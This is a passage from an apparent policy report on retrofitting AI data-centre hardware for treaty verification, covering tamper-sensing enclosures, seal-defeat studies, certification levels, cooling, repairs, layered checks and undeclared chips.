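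Neither practice transfers directly to AI servers. A bank's module protects a secret, so erasing the secret keeps it from a thief, but an accelerator without its secrets can still train a model. A container of nuclear material can stay shut for years, whereas a server gives off kilowatts of heat that must be removed, and it sometimes needs repairs.

### Sensing an intrusion

The traditional sensor is a conductive mesh in the wall of the enclosure. If someone cuts or pierces the mesh, its resistance or capacitance changes, and a circuit measures the change. IBM's coprocessors, plug-in cards that store and use cryptographic keys, combine a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. Meshes are hard to make and hard to extend to a whole server, and they cannot be resealed once opened.

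A radio sensor avoids some of these problems. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so the received signal is a kind of fingerprint of the contents. The sensor records a reference H₀ when the case is known to be intact, and raises an alarm when a later measurement H_t differs from it by too much:

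$$d(H_0, H_t) > \tau.$$

A lower threshold τ catches smaller intrusions but causes more false alarms, because fans and temperature changes also alter the signal. In the tests, a robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid. The sensor detected needles 0.1 mm thick in an empty box and, over ten days, reliably detected needles 1 mm thick in a running server.

This suits a retrofit, since a few antennas can cover a whole server and can record a new reference after a repair. But the test lasted only ten days, and the equipment has to work for years. Staat and colleagues also assumed that an attacker could not predict how tampering would change the signal, but a state could buy the same server and practise on it.

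Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, allow for such an attacker. They add a panel of 64 small reflectors and keep its settings secret, so an attacker can no longer use a copy of the server to learn what the sensor will measure. The panel also helps with radio regulations. The original sensor used 7 gigahertz of spectrum, which could interfere with other users. With the full 7 gigahertz, the sensor missed none of 250 needle insertions into a desktop computer, but with only 20 megahertz it missed 77%. In a further test in the same 20-megahertz band, it missed between 36% and 70%, depending on the panel's settings.

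A third approach uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which measures tiny manufacturing irregularities in the enclosure's walls, for instance in the electrical properties of an embedded mesh, and computes a secret key from them. If someone damages a wall, the measurements change and the key is lost. This works without a battery, whereas a mesh or radio sensor needs one in case the mains power fails. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. They would combine the PUF with active sensors that respond in about a millisecond.

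### Reporting, erasing and disabling

The mildest response to an intrusion is to report it. Because an alarm message is easy to block, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) propose in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that the device regularly send an "All OK" signal, whose correct form only the inspectors know, and stop when it detects an intrusion. The signal needs no more than a few bits a minute. But 10,000 sealed servers sending three bits a minute each would together send 500 bits a second that the owner cannot interpret, and the owner might suspect a hidden message.

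The next step is to erase keys. An added device can easily erase its own keys, after which it can no longer sign certificates for the verifier. It probably cannot erase the private key that Nvidia fuses into each accelerator, unless Nvidia has provided a way. The accelerator still works in either case.

A PUF could also disable the accelerator if the chip's firmware were encrypted with the enclosure's key, because the chip could not start once the key was gone. But Petrie and Aarne argue that a state would need only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to run all its chips, and a single employee of the maker could leak it.

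The last option is to disable the chip permanently.

| Response | Can engineers add it to existing accelerators? | What the owner has after breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the "All OK" signal | Yes | A working accelerator |
| Erase keys in an added device | Yes | A working accelerator that cannot certify its work |
| Destroy the chip with a surge from charged capacitors | Yes | Scrap |
| Trigger antifuses (one-time switches) built into the chip | No, only in new designs | Scrap |

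Some evidence suggests that the third response is practical. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), researchers presented a self-destruct mechanism for graphics processors. The mechanism is made from commercially available products, and they described it as immediately deployable.

Owners will ask who else could trigger the destructive mechanism. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping it and the sensors separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them over a network. False alarms are a more ordinary danger. If one enclosure in a thousand went off by mistake each year, a fleet of a million accelerators would lose about 1,000 of them a year. Staat and colleagues argue that the system must also treat any loss of power to the sensor as tampering, because someone could have altered the sensor while it was off. If the response to tampering were destructive, a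 blackout that outlasted the batteries could ruin a whole data centre.

### What a security certificate tests

FIPS 140, the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible signs. From Level 3 up, a module has to detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. Level 4 requires protection on all sides. According to Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, it also requires protection against extreme temperatures and voltage changes, which might make the module fail in a way that helps an attacker.

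In November 1998, a coprocessor that IBM had introduced in August 1997 became the first product validated at Level 4. IBM's later 4769 and 4770 cards also reached Level 4. The 4769's certificate expired on 21 September 2026, according to sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. It was issued under an older version of the standard, so its expiry doesn't indicate whether anyone has found a weakness.

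Private Machines has applied the same protection to larger equipment. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes the company's ENFORCER R1 as a Level 4 enclosure that erases its secrets immediately after a physical tamper event. The company also sells a server that HashiCorp's *Private Machines* calls the world's first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4. That is a vendor's claim, but it suggests the method can protect a whole server, not just a card.

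The H100 reached only FIPS Level 2, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. An owner who opens an H100 may leave traces, but Level 2 does not require the chip to respond to tampering.

Petrie and Aarne report that by April 2025 nobody had publicly broken the Level 4 products then on sale, although someone had broken an older IBM coprocessor. The best-known such attack, which two Cambridge researchers published in 2001, extracted keys through the card's software and left the enclosure intact. This record is encouraging, but makers keep their designs secret, and a state that had broken a product would have no reason to announce it. Certification shows that a laboratory checked a product against a list of requirements, but not how much a state would have to spend to break it.

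### The Los Alamos seal tests

There is much more evidence on seals. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to defeat them. Defeating a seal means removing it and then resealing the container, with the same seal or a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team studied 244 designs in detail and defeated all of them with tools and methods available to almost anyone. About 19% of the designs played a role in nuclear safeguards, according to *Research on Improving Cargo Security* (Johnston, 2006).

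| Fastest attack on each seal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of defeating another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The times are for one well-practised person, who at the median speed could defeat one seal on each of 256 eight-accelerator servers in about three hours. Spending more on seals would not have helped much, since each extra dollar in a seal's price added only 0.3 seconds to the average attack. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, had already found that high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

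These results need some caution, because only 7% of the team's 393 attacks went through rigorous blind tests with real users or inspectors. For another 34%, no user was available, so the team relied on its own judgement. The seals are also at least twenty years old. But the team was small and used simple methods, and a state could do much better.

Johnston says 60% of the attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes in how people install and inspect seals. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks and practise on defeated seals. The 2002 study found that users almost never made such changes. Los Alamos National Laboratory stresses that seals are only one part of a security programme, so a defeated seal does not mean the whole programme has failed.

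Johnston's team thinks ordinary seals have a basic design fault because they must preserve the evidence of a break-in until an inspector comes, which gives the intruder time to hide it or fit a fresh seal. The team's alternative is a seal that stores a secret and erases it when someone opens the seal. One prototype, built from less than $8 of parts, displays the time of entry and a code for that minute. Only the inspectors know the right codes, so an intruder cannot build a replacement that displays them. The seal works on the same principle as a bank's module that erases its keys, but is much cheaper.

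Treaty inspectors face a difficulty that commercial users of seals rarely do. Johnston and colleagues note that inspectors may have to watch while the facility's own staff attach and remove the seals. The staff could leave a seal slightly open or swap it for another. Inspectors of AI servers would need the right to handle the seals themselves, or at least to choose at random which ones to keep and examine.

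Cameras would help against all of this, and most data centres already have them. Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. That is probably true, but a training run like DeepSeek's would need only 0.2% of a fleet of a million accelerators. Johnston and colleagues consider much surveillance equipment highly vulnerable to false signals, so the verifier would have to protect the cameras too.

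### The price of one more enclosure

If states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, as Petrie and Aarne judge, the cost of each one matters more to a covert cheater than whether an attack is possible. The state pays once to develop an attack and then again for each enclosure it opens:

$$\text{total cost} = F + m\,c,$$

where F is the cost of developing the attack, m the number of enclosures and c the cost of opening each one. For DeepSeek's 2,048 accelerators, in eight-accelerator servers, m is 256. If c is $10,000, opening them all costs $2.6 million, which is less than the $5.6 million in rent that DeepSeek reported for V3. If c is $1 million, it costs $256 million.

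The state could instead buy smuggled chips. At a rough price of $30,000 each, 2,048 H100s would cost about $61 million, or $240,000 for every eight. A state that can get them at that price has no reason to spend more than $240,000 on opening a sealed server that holds eight. To be strong enough against covert cheating, an enclosure therefore only needs to cost more to defeat than its contents cost to replace, at least until smuggling becomes harder.

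Besides money, c includes the risk that an attempt fails and sets off the response. If each attempt fails visibly with probability q, the state opens all m enclosures unnoticed with probability (1 − q)^m. The table uses q = 1%.

| Accelerators in each enclosure | Enclosures to open for about 2,048 accelerators | Chance that none of the attempts fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | About one in a billion |
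| 8 | 256 | 8% |
| 72 | 29 | 75% |

An attack that works 99 times out of 100 is therefore good enough against sealed racks but almost certain to fail against individually sealed chips. Cankaya makes the same point about covert attacks in general, which must get past every layer of defence on every attempt.

The calculation assumes that the verifier recognises a failed attempt. A chip destroyed by its enclosure may look like any other dead chip, so inspectors would have to examine every enclosure that stops responding.

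In an open breach, a state that fails to open an enclosure safely loses only the accelerators inside it. If half its attempts destroy the contents, it still keeps half its fleet.

### Getting the heat out

A B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the 72 accelerators in a rack can produce about 86 kilowatts, not counting other parts. Removing this heat takes about two litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. Air-cooled servers need openings because they require a large airflow. Eight H100s at 700 watts each produce 5.6 kilowatts, which takes about 0.3 cubic metres of air a second to remove if the air warms by 15°C.

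One solution is to run the enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler. The wall then has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. The other is to put the wall around both chip and cooler and let the heat out through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to do this:

- Air could pass through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure. A radio sensor could check the foam's shape.
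- Cooling pipes could go through the wall behind a similar barrier that lets liquid pass.
- The liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and give up its heat to an outside loop through a heat exchanger at the wall.

The closed loop leaves the fewest openings, but someone would have to open the enclosure to fix a leak or a broken pump. Foam would slow the air, so the fans would have to work harder. Moving fans also disturb the signal that a radio sensor relies on.

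### Repairs

Owners can add seals quickly, but they cannot leave them closed for long if the hardware keeps failing. Meta's report on Llama 3 attributes 148 interruptions to faulty accelerators and 72 to faults in their memory, over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Scaled up to a year, that is

$$\frac{220}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 9\%$$

of the accelerators. This is probably higher than the rate of repairs, because restarting a machine can clear some faults. If each accelerator has an independent probability f of a fault in a year, an enclosure with n accelerators gets through the year without one with probability (1 − f)^n. The table includes lower rates, which may be closer to the share of faults that need a repair.

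| Yearly fault rate | 8 accelerators | 72 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 48% |
| 3% | 78% | 11% |
| 9% | 47% | 0.1% |

Even at 1%, about half of all sealed racks would have a fault within a year. The figures also exclude the host processors, power supplies, pumps and network cards in the same box.

Spare accelerators can postpone the repair, much as extra memory in solid-state drives replaces worn-out parts. At a 9% annual fault rate, a rack of 72 loses six or seven accelerators a year on average. If the owner needs only 61, the rack has 11 spares and about a 97% chance of lasting the year. The spares can work until others fail. Over the year, an average of about three accelerators would be out of action, or 4.5% of the rack. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level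 support.

The effect of a failed accelerator also depends on the network's design. In an NVL72, every accelerator connects to central switches, so the others can keep working if one fails. Google's TPUs connect to their neighbours in a grid, so one failure disrupts the routes between the rest.

Someone eventually has to open each enclosure under supervision. In a fleet of a million accelerators, a 9% annual fault rate means about 250 faults a day. If inspectors had to attend each repair, they would need permanent teams at every large site. If the racks contained enough spares, inspectors could instead open each of the roughly 14,000 racks once a year, or about 38 a day, plus the few that ran out of spares early.

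Opening an enclosure also gives the owner a chance to cheat. Inspectors would have to check every new part, and the owner would have to account for every old one, since an accelerator reported as dead might go to a secret site. The owner will not want to hand over a chip that may still hold data, so the two sides could agree to destroy it on the spot. After an opening, a mesh enclosure needs a new mesh, while a radio sensor only needs to record a new reference. Inspectors must first make sure nobody has tampered with the server, because the sensor would not detect changes already included in the reference.

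### Chip, server, rack or building

The verifier can draw the boundary at different sizes, and the choice affects security, repairs and the speed of installation.

| Boundary | Adding it to existing machines | What one break-in opens | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Hardest, since it must fit around the chip's cooling | 1 accelerator | Replace the chip with its enclosure |
| Server | Possible, with a new way to let air or liquid through | 8 accelerators | Roughly two openings every three years at a 9% fault rate |
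| Rack | Easier, since racks have standard dimensions | 72 accelerators | Yearly, with spares |
| Building | Easiest | Everything inside | Routine, under the eyes of guards |

Chip-level protection is mainly an option for new designs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building licence checks into many parts of a new chip to stop a state that openly tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. The proposal relies partly on the claim that modern circuits are too small for most common editing tools to alter. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h, who also posts there for the enclosure company TamperSec, argues that an H100's circuits are still within the limits of the best tools. He has a commercial interest in enclosures, but *Embedded Off-Switches* also lists them as a further defence.

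Sealing each server separately leaves the cables between servers exposed. A sealed rack encloses the fast links between its 72 accelerators, which a network card cannot monitor, and leaves the verifier fewer connections through the wall to check. However, a rack enclosure has a larger surface where a flaw could exist, and a state has to defeat only 29 racks to free as many chips as DeepSeek used.

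Some owners may want protected racks for their own reasons. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out how to protect AI models from theft, calls for shielded rack enclosures around the systems that process them and requires entrances that let people in one at a time. The shielding is meant to stop signals from getting out and would not reveal tampering by the owner, but its inclusion in the standard shows that at least some security specialists consider enclosed racks workable for AI systems.

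A fence with guarded gates can seal a whole building. Scher and Thiergart base this approach on START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which provided for continuous monitoring at the gates of certain factories. They think the parties could set up joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre in less than two years, and that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. Inspectors could start counting chips by their unique identifiers within a year. Cankaya would also guard the building, because he doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to guarantee that unguarded hardware can resist a highly capable state.

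Of these boundaries, only the building needs almost no new hardware, and it keeps repairs easy. But it is weak against an open breach. Enclosures that could still disable the chips after the guards have gone are the least developed option for AI servers.

### Products under development

Of the companies recommended for a flexHEG grant in 2024, TamperSec works most directly on this problem. In a job advertisement, jonathan h describes its product as a physical enclosure for AI hardware that prevents even nanometre-scale changes to the chips. The company was hiring engineers to design sensor layers and conductive traces, so the product apparently includes a form of mesh. TamperSec does not appear to have published a specification or test results, and the nanometre claim comes only from the company itself.

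The established suppliers have moved to the newer version of the standard, FIPS 140-3. Private Machines' successor product, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Utimaco, which sells modules for storing keys, is seeking Level 4 certification for one of them. These products protect keys, so certifying them would not show whether the same methods can survive years of heat and repairs around a rack of accelerators.

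## Combining several retrofits in one agreement

A verifier can install several retrofits in the same data centre, so a state that defeats one must still defeat the others. Baker and colleagues give the most detailed plan, which has six "layers" of verification. It covers only AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months.

### The six layers

| Layer | Evidence it uses | Adding it to existing chips |
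|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records from secure boot and confidential computing | Only where the maker built the features in, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips or servers | Possible, but the most revealing taps need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Sensors | Power use and other physical readings, plus re-computation of samples | Possible |
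| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations deliberately | Needs no hardware |
| Interviews | Staff who give violations away by accident | Needs no hardware |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Needs no hardware |

Baker and colleagues count a guarantee processor on a network card as a kind of tap. They claim that any one of the six layers, fully built, could verify compliance alone. This follows partly from their definition of a layer, which must include a method for each of four tasks:

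- confirming that the owner did the work it declared
- confirming that this work followed the rules
- confirming that the declared data centres did no other large job
- confirming that the owner has no undeclared data centres

A tap provides information only about the building it is in, so the tap layer needs another method for the fourth task, such as tracking every chip from the factory until its destruction. The tap and sensor layers also overlap, because both would rely on separate trusted chips for the second task. Baker and colleagues describe only one method for that task outside the accelerator, which is to test the declared models on those chips.

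Layers can also interfere with each other. For example, confidential computing encrypts traffic that a tap needs to read. The owner could share the decryption keys with trusted chips under its own supervision, or use confidential computing only for occasional tests on a few machines.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states will be able to get around the three technical layers until research advances much further.

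### Two other verdicts

In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined similar agreements for Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
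- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

They still conclude that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, though they rate such rules as unverifiable today.

Ansari is more pessimistic. He compares 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature: on-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He warns that chip manufacturing may spread to more companies in that time and become harder to control.

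Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Ansari rates what engineers have publicly shown, and takes the more cautious rating when his sources differ. Harack and colleagues ask what a determined effort could produce, and a mechanism without a prototype today could be ready in five years. They also rely on different equipment, since one of their two schemes uses the confidential computing that some chips already have and the other adds new hardware to the network. Harack and colleagues agree that new mechanisms on the chip would take years, but think devices outside it might take only several months.

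The eight-year wait therefore doesn't apply to most retrofits. But "several months" is optimistic, because some parts of Cankaya's system of taps and auditing rooms don't exist yet.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose three checks each catch half of all violations. If they fail independently, all three miss a violation 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so together they catch 87.5%. If all three depend on the same key or guarded door, a state that defeats that one safeguard defeats all three checks, and they may catch only half.

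Most real combinations lie between these extremes. If the state has a chance s of defeating something all the checks share, the combined chance of detection cannot exceed 1 − s, however many checks the verifier adds. If s is 30% and each check still catches half of violations overall, three checks catch about 68%, and a hundred would catch just under 70%.

In an example from Harack and colleagues, a state has a 20% chance of getting around one check and a 5% chance of getting around a second, independent one, so its chance of getting around both is 1%. They suggest running their own two schemes in parallel because the evidence comes from different hardware. But both schemes send that evidence to the same neutral data centre and need the same monitoring of the machines. If the state had a 3% chance of corrupting that data centre, it would have at least a 3% chance of getting around both schemes.

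The retrofits in earlier sections share several such dependences.

| Shared dependence | Retrofits that rely on it |
|---|---|
| The maker's signing key and firmware | Firmware licences, fixed groups of chips, attestation by the accelerator |
| Private keys inside chips | Attestation, location checks |
| Guards, cameras and inspectors at the building | Removed cables, taps, replacement network cards, seals, power meters |
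| A trusted place to examine records | Re-computation, checks on attested training logs |
| A complete list of the owner's chips | Nearly all of them |

A licence and a location check are a weak combination against a state that controls the chipmaker, because the chipmaker could supply both firmware without the licence check and copies of the chips' private keys. A licence and a network tap work better together, because the state would need the chipmaker's help to defeat the licence and would have to get past guards to tamper with the tap. Adding seals and power meters to the tap helps less than the number of devices suggests, because corrupt guards could let someone interfere with all of them.

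More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags an honest owner in 2% of months, at least one will do so in about 6% of months. Acting only when at least two checks agree would cut false alarms to about 0.1% of months, but that rule would catch a real violation only half the time, no better than one check alone. It makes more sense to investigate after a single alarm and save penalties for stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues propose an escalation of this kind, which starts with a request for clarification and can go as far as switching off the suspected machines during an investigation.

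A cheater will also choose the kind of violation that the verifier is least likely to detect. If three layers catch 87.5% of violations in declared data centres but the verifier has only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared data centre, a sensible cheater will build an undeclared one. The verifier's chance of detection is then about 30%, and adding equipment to declared data centres will not raise it.

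### A timetable for one data centre

The example here is a data centre with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers and an owner who cooperates. The table lists published estimates separately from inferences, which are based on assumed working speeds.

| Time after the agreement | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Count chips, install cameras and simple seals | Published: Scher and Thiergart say inspections could begin immediately. Inferred: 20 teams taking ten minutes a server need about 100 hours |
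| First two months | Remove cables between groups of chips | Inferred: 20 technicians taking a minute for each of 100,000 cables need about 83 hours |
| Months 2 to 6 | Switch on attestation where the servers support it, fit power meters to racks | Inferred, since both use existing products |
| Months 6 to 18 | Install taps and an auditing room | Published: Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take several months. Inferred: the later date, because of the missing parts |
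| Month 12 or later | Install firmware licences | Published: Petrie's best case for a maker that cooperates |
| Years 2 to 3 | Add secure processors in protective enclosures | Published: Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop the processor and another to make and install it. Inferred: the enclosures keep the same pace |

Seals come first because later evidence is more reliable if nobody has opened the servers in the meantime. Removing the cables is a temporary measure that would hurt many honest users, and the verifier could allow some cables back once taps can check the traffic.

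Development takes up most of the three years. If fitting an enclosure takes two hours, 50 teams could finish all 12,500 servers in 500 hours, or about three months of normal working hours. Governments could therefore save more time by paying for development before an agreement than by hiring more installers after it. Until the enclosures arrive, almost everything except the licences depends on the building's guards.

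States may also want to start slowly for political reasons. Harack and colleagues suggest exempting a limited number of sensitive sites at first. An owner could also commit to its records immediately but reveal them only after a delay, which the parties would shorten as trust grew. However, a false record could go unnoticed until the delay ended.

A draft treaty published to accompany a book that warns of human extinction from AI already provides for retrofits. Its inspectors may use them along with cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running declared work. The inspectorate may also limit the speed of links between chips. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the accelerators must stay switched off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they are off. This rule would give owners a strong reason to help install retrofits quickly.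 It would also cover the years before the enclosures are ready, provided that the inspectors can stay.

### The day after inspectors leave

The table assumes that the owner expels everyone, keeps the building, and has spare cables, spare network cards and 100 technicians working around the clock.

| Retrofit | The accelerators on the next day | Delay before unrestricted use |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation, location checks, taps, power meters | Running at full speed | None |
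| Tamper-evident seals | Running at full speed | None |
| Removed cables | Running in small groups | About 17 hours |
| Network cards that block unapproved traffic | Running in separate servers or racks | About a week, at ten minutes a card |
| Firmware licences | Running until the current licences expire | However long it takes to defeat the firmware |
| Self-disabling enclosures with a licence check inside | Running until the current licences expire | However long it takes to open enclosures without destroying the chips |

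Most retrofits therefore give only a warning, and switching machines off is no safer, because the owner can switch them back on. A warning still has some value because it gives the other parties time to respond, for example with sanctions, an end to their own restraint or, in the extreme cases that Baker and colleagues mention, cyber or military attacks. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, the data centre's 100,000 accelerators would need about 29 days for a training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would leave much less time, since the same accelerators could in principle complete all of its chip-hours in little more than a day.

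Expiring licences and self-disabling enclosures are the only retrofits meant to deny the owner the use of its chips, and each depends on the other. If the owner never opens an enclosure that reacts only to intrusion, the accelerators inside keep working. An expired licence stops the accelerators, but without an enclosure the owner's engineers can tamper with them undisturbed. When the two are combined, a secure processor inside the enclosure stops the server when its licence runs out, and the enclosure destroys the chips if someone tries to remove that processor. The licence check then doesn't have to be in the chipmaker's firmware.

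Even under this combination, the owner can still do the computing that its unexpired licences permit. For 100,000 accelerators with new seven-day licences, that is about 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

The location of the licence issuer matters too. Harack and colleagues point out that a host state can always seize equipment on its territory by force, even if foreign guards protect it as they would an embassy. The owner's country could therefore seize an issuer on its territory, along with the signing key. If the issuer is abroad, the owner depends on a foreign power to keep its machines running.

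Baker and colleagues offer a compromise in which a few of the owner's chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors everything those chips send. No foreign party could then shut down the owner's chips, but the owner could keep licensing them after a breach. The licence would therefore provide only another warning of a breach. A state cannot be fully protected against a foreign shutdown while also ensuring that a rival cannot leave the agreement and keep using its chips.

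### Chips nobody declared

Engineers cannot retrofit a chip they don't know about. Retrofits would therefore miss many chips sold before any agreement, since Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, which are hard to find and may be small if training can be spread across many sites. This works well for new chips because few factories make them. For existing chips, inspectors would have to compare sales records with the chips they can find and ask the owner to explain any difference. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could establish the location and owner of many existing chips this way, but call it a challenge.

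Satellite images, financial records and information from suppliers can help, but a small site leaves little to detect. If the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were H100s running at full power, they would draw about 1.4 megawatts, not counting cooling, and an ordinary factory can use that much.

The remaining evidence comes from intelligence agencies and people who know about the site. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between employees and the verifier, which the state could not easily cut off, and rewards only for reports that someone else can confirm. They note that large AI projects involve many people. Google's paper on its first Gemini models, for instance, lists 1,254 contributors.

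Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers would be much use against military or secret government projects, because the state can choose loyal staff, keep everyone else uninformed and threaten families. They also consider methods based on personnel too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. Baker and colleagues count such methods as three of their six layers, but admit that nobody knows how effective they would be.

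The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about a project. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of telling the verifier, a project with 200 such people has an 87% chance of exposure, while one with 20 has an 18% chance. Threats and careful selection of people would lower both figures. Tampering with monitored machines requires specialists in breaking hardware, and one researcher interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers. A state with undeclared chips needs people to build, supply and run the site, but it doesn't need those specialists. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project requires.
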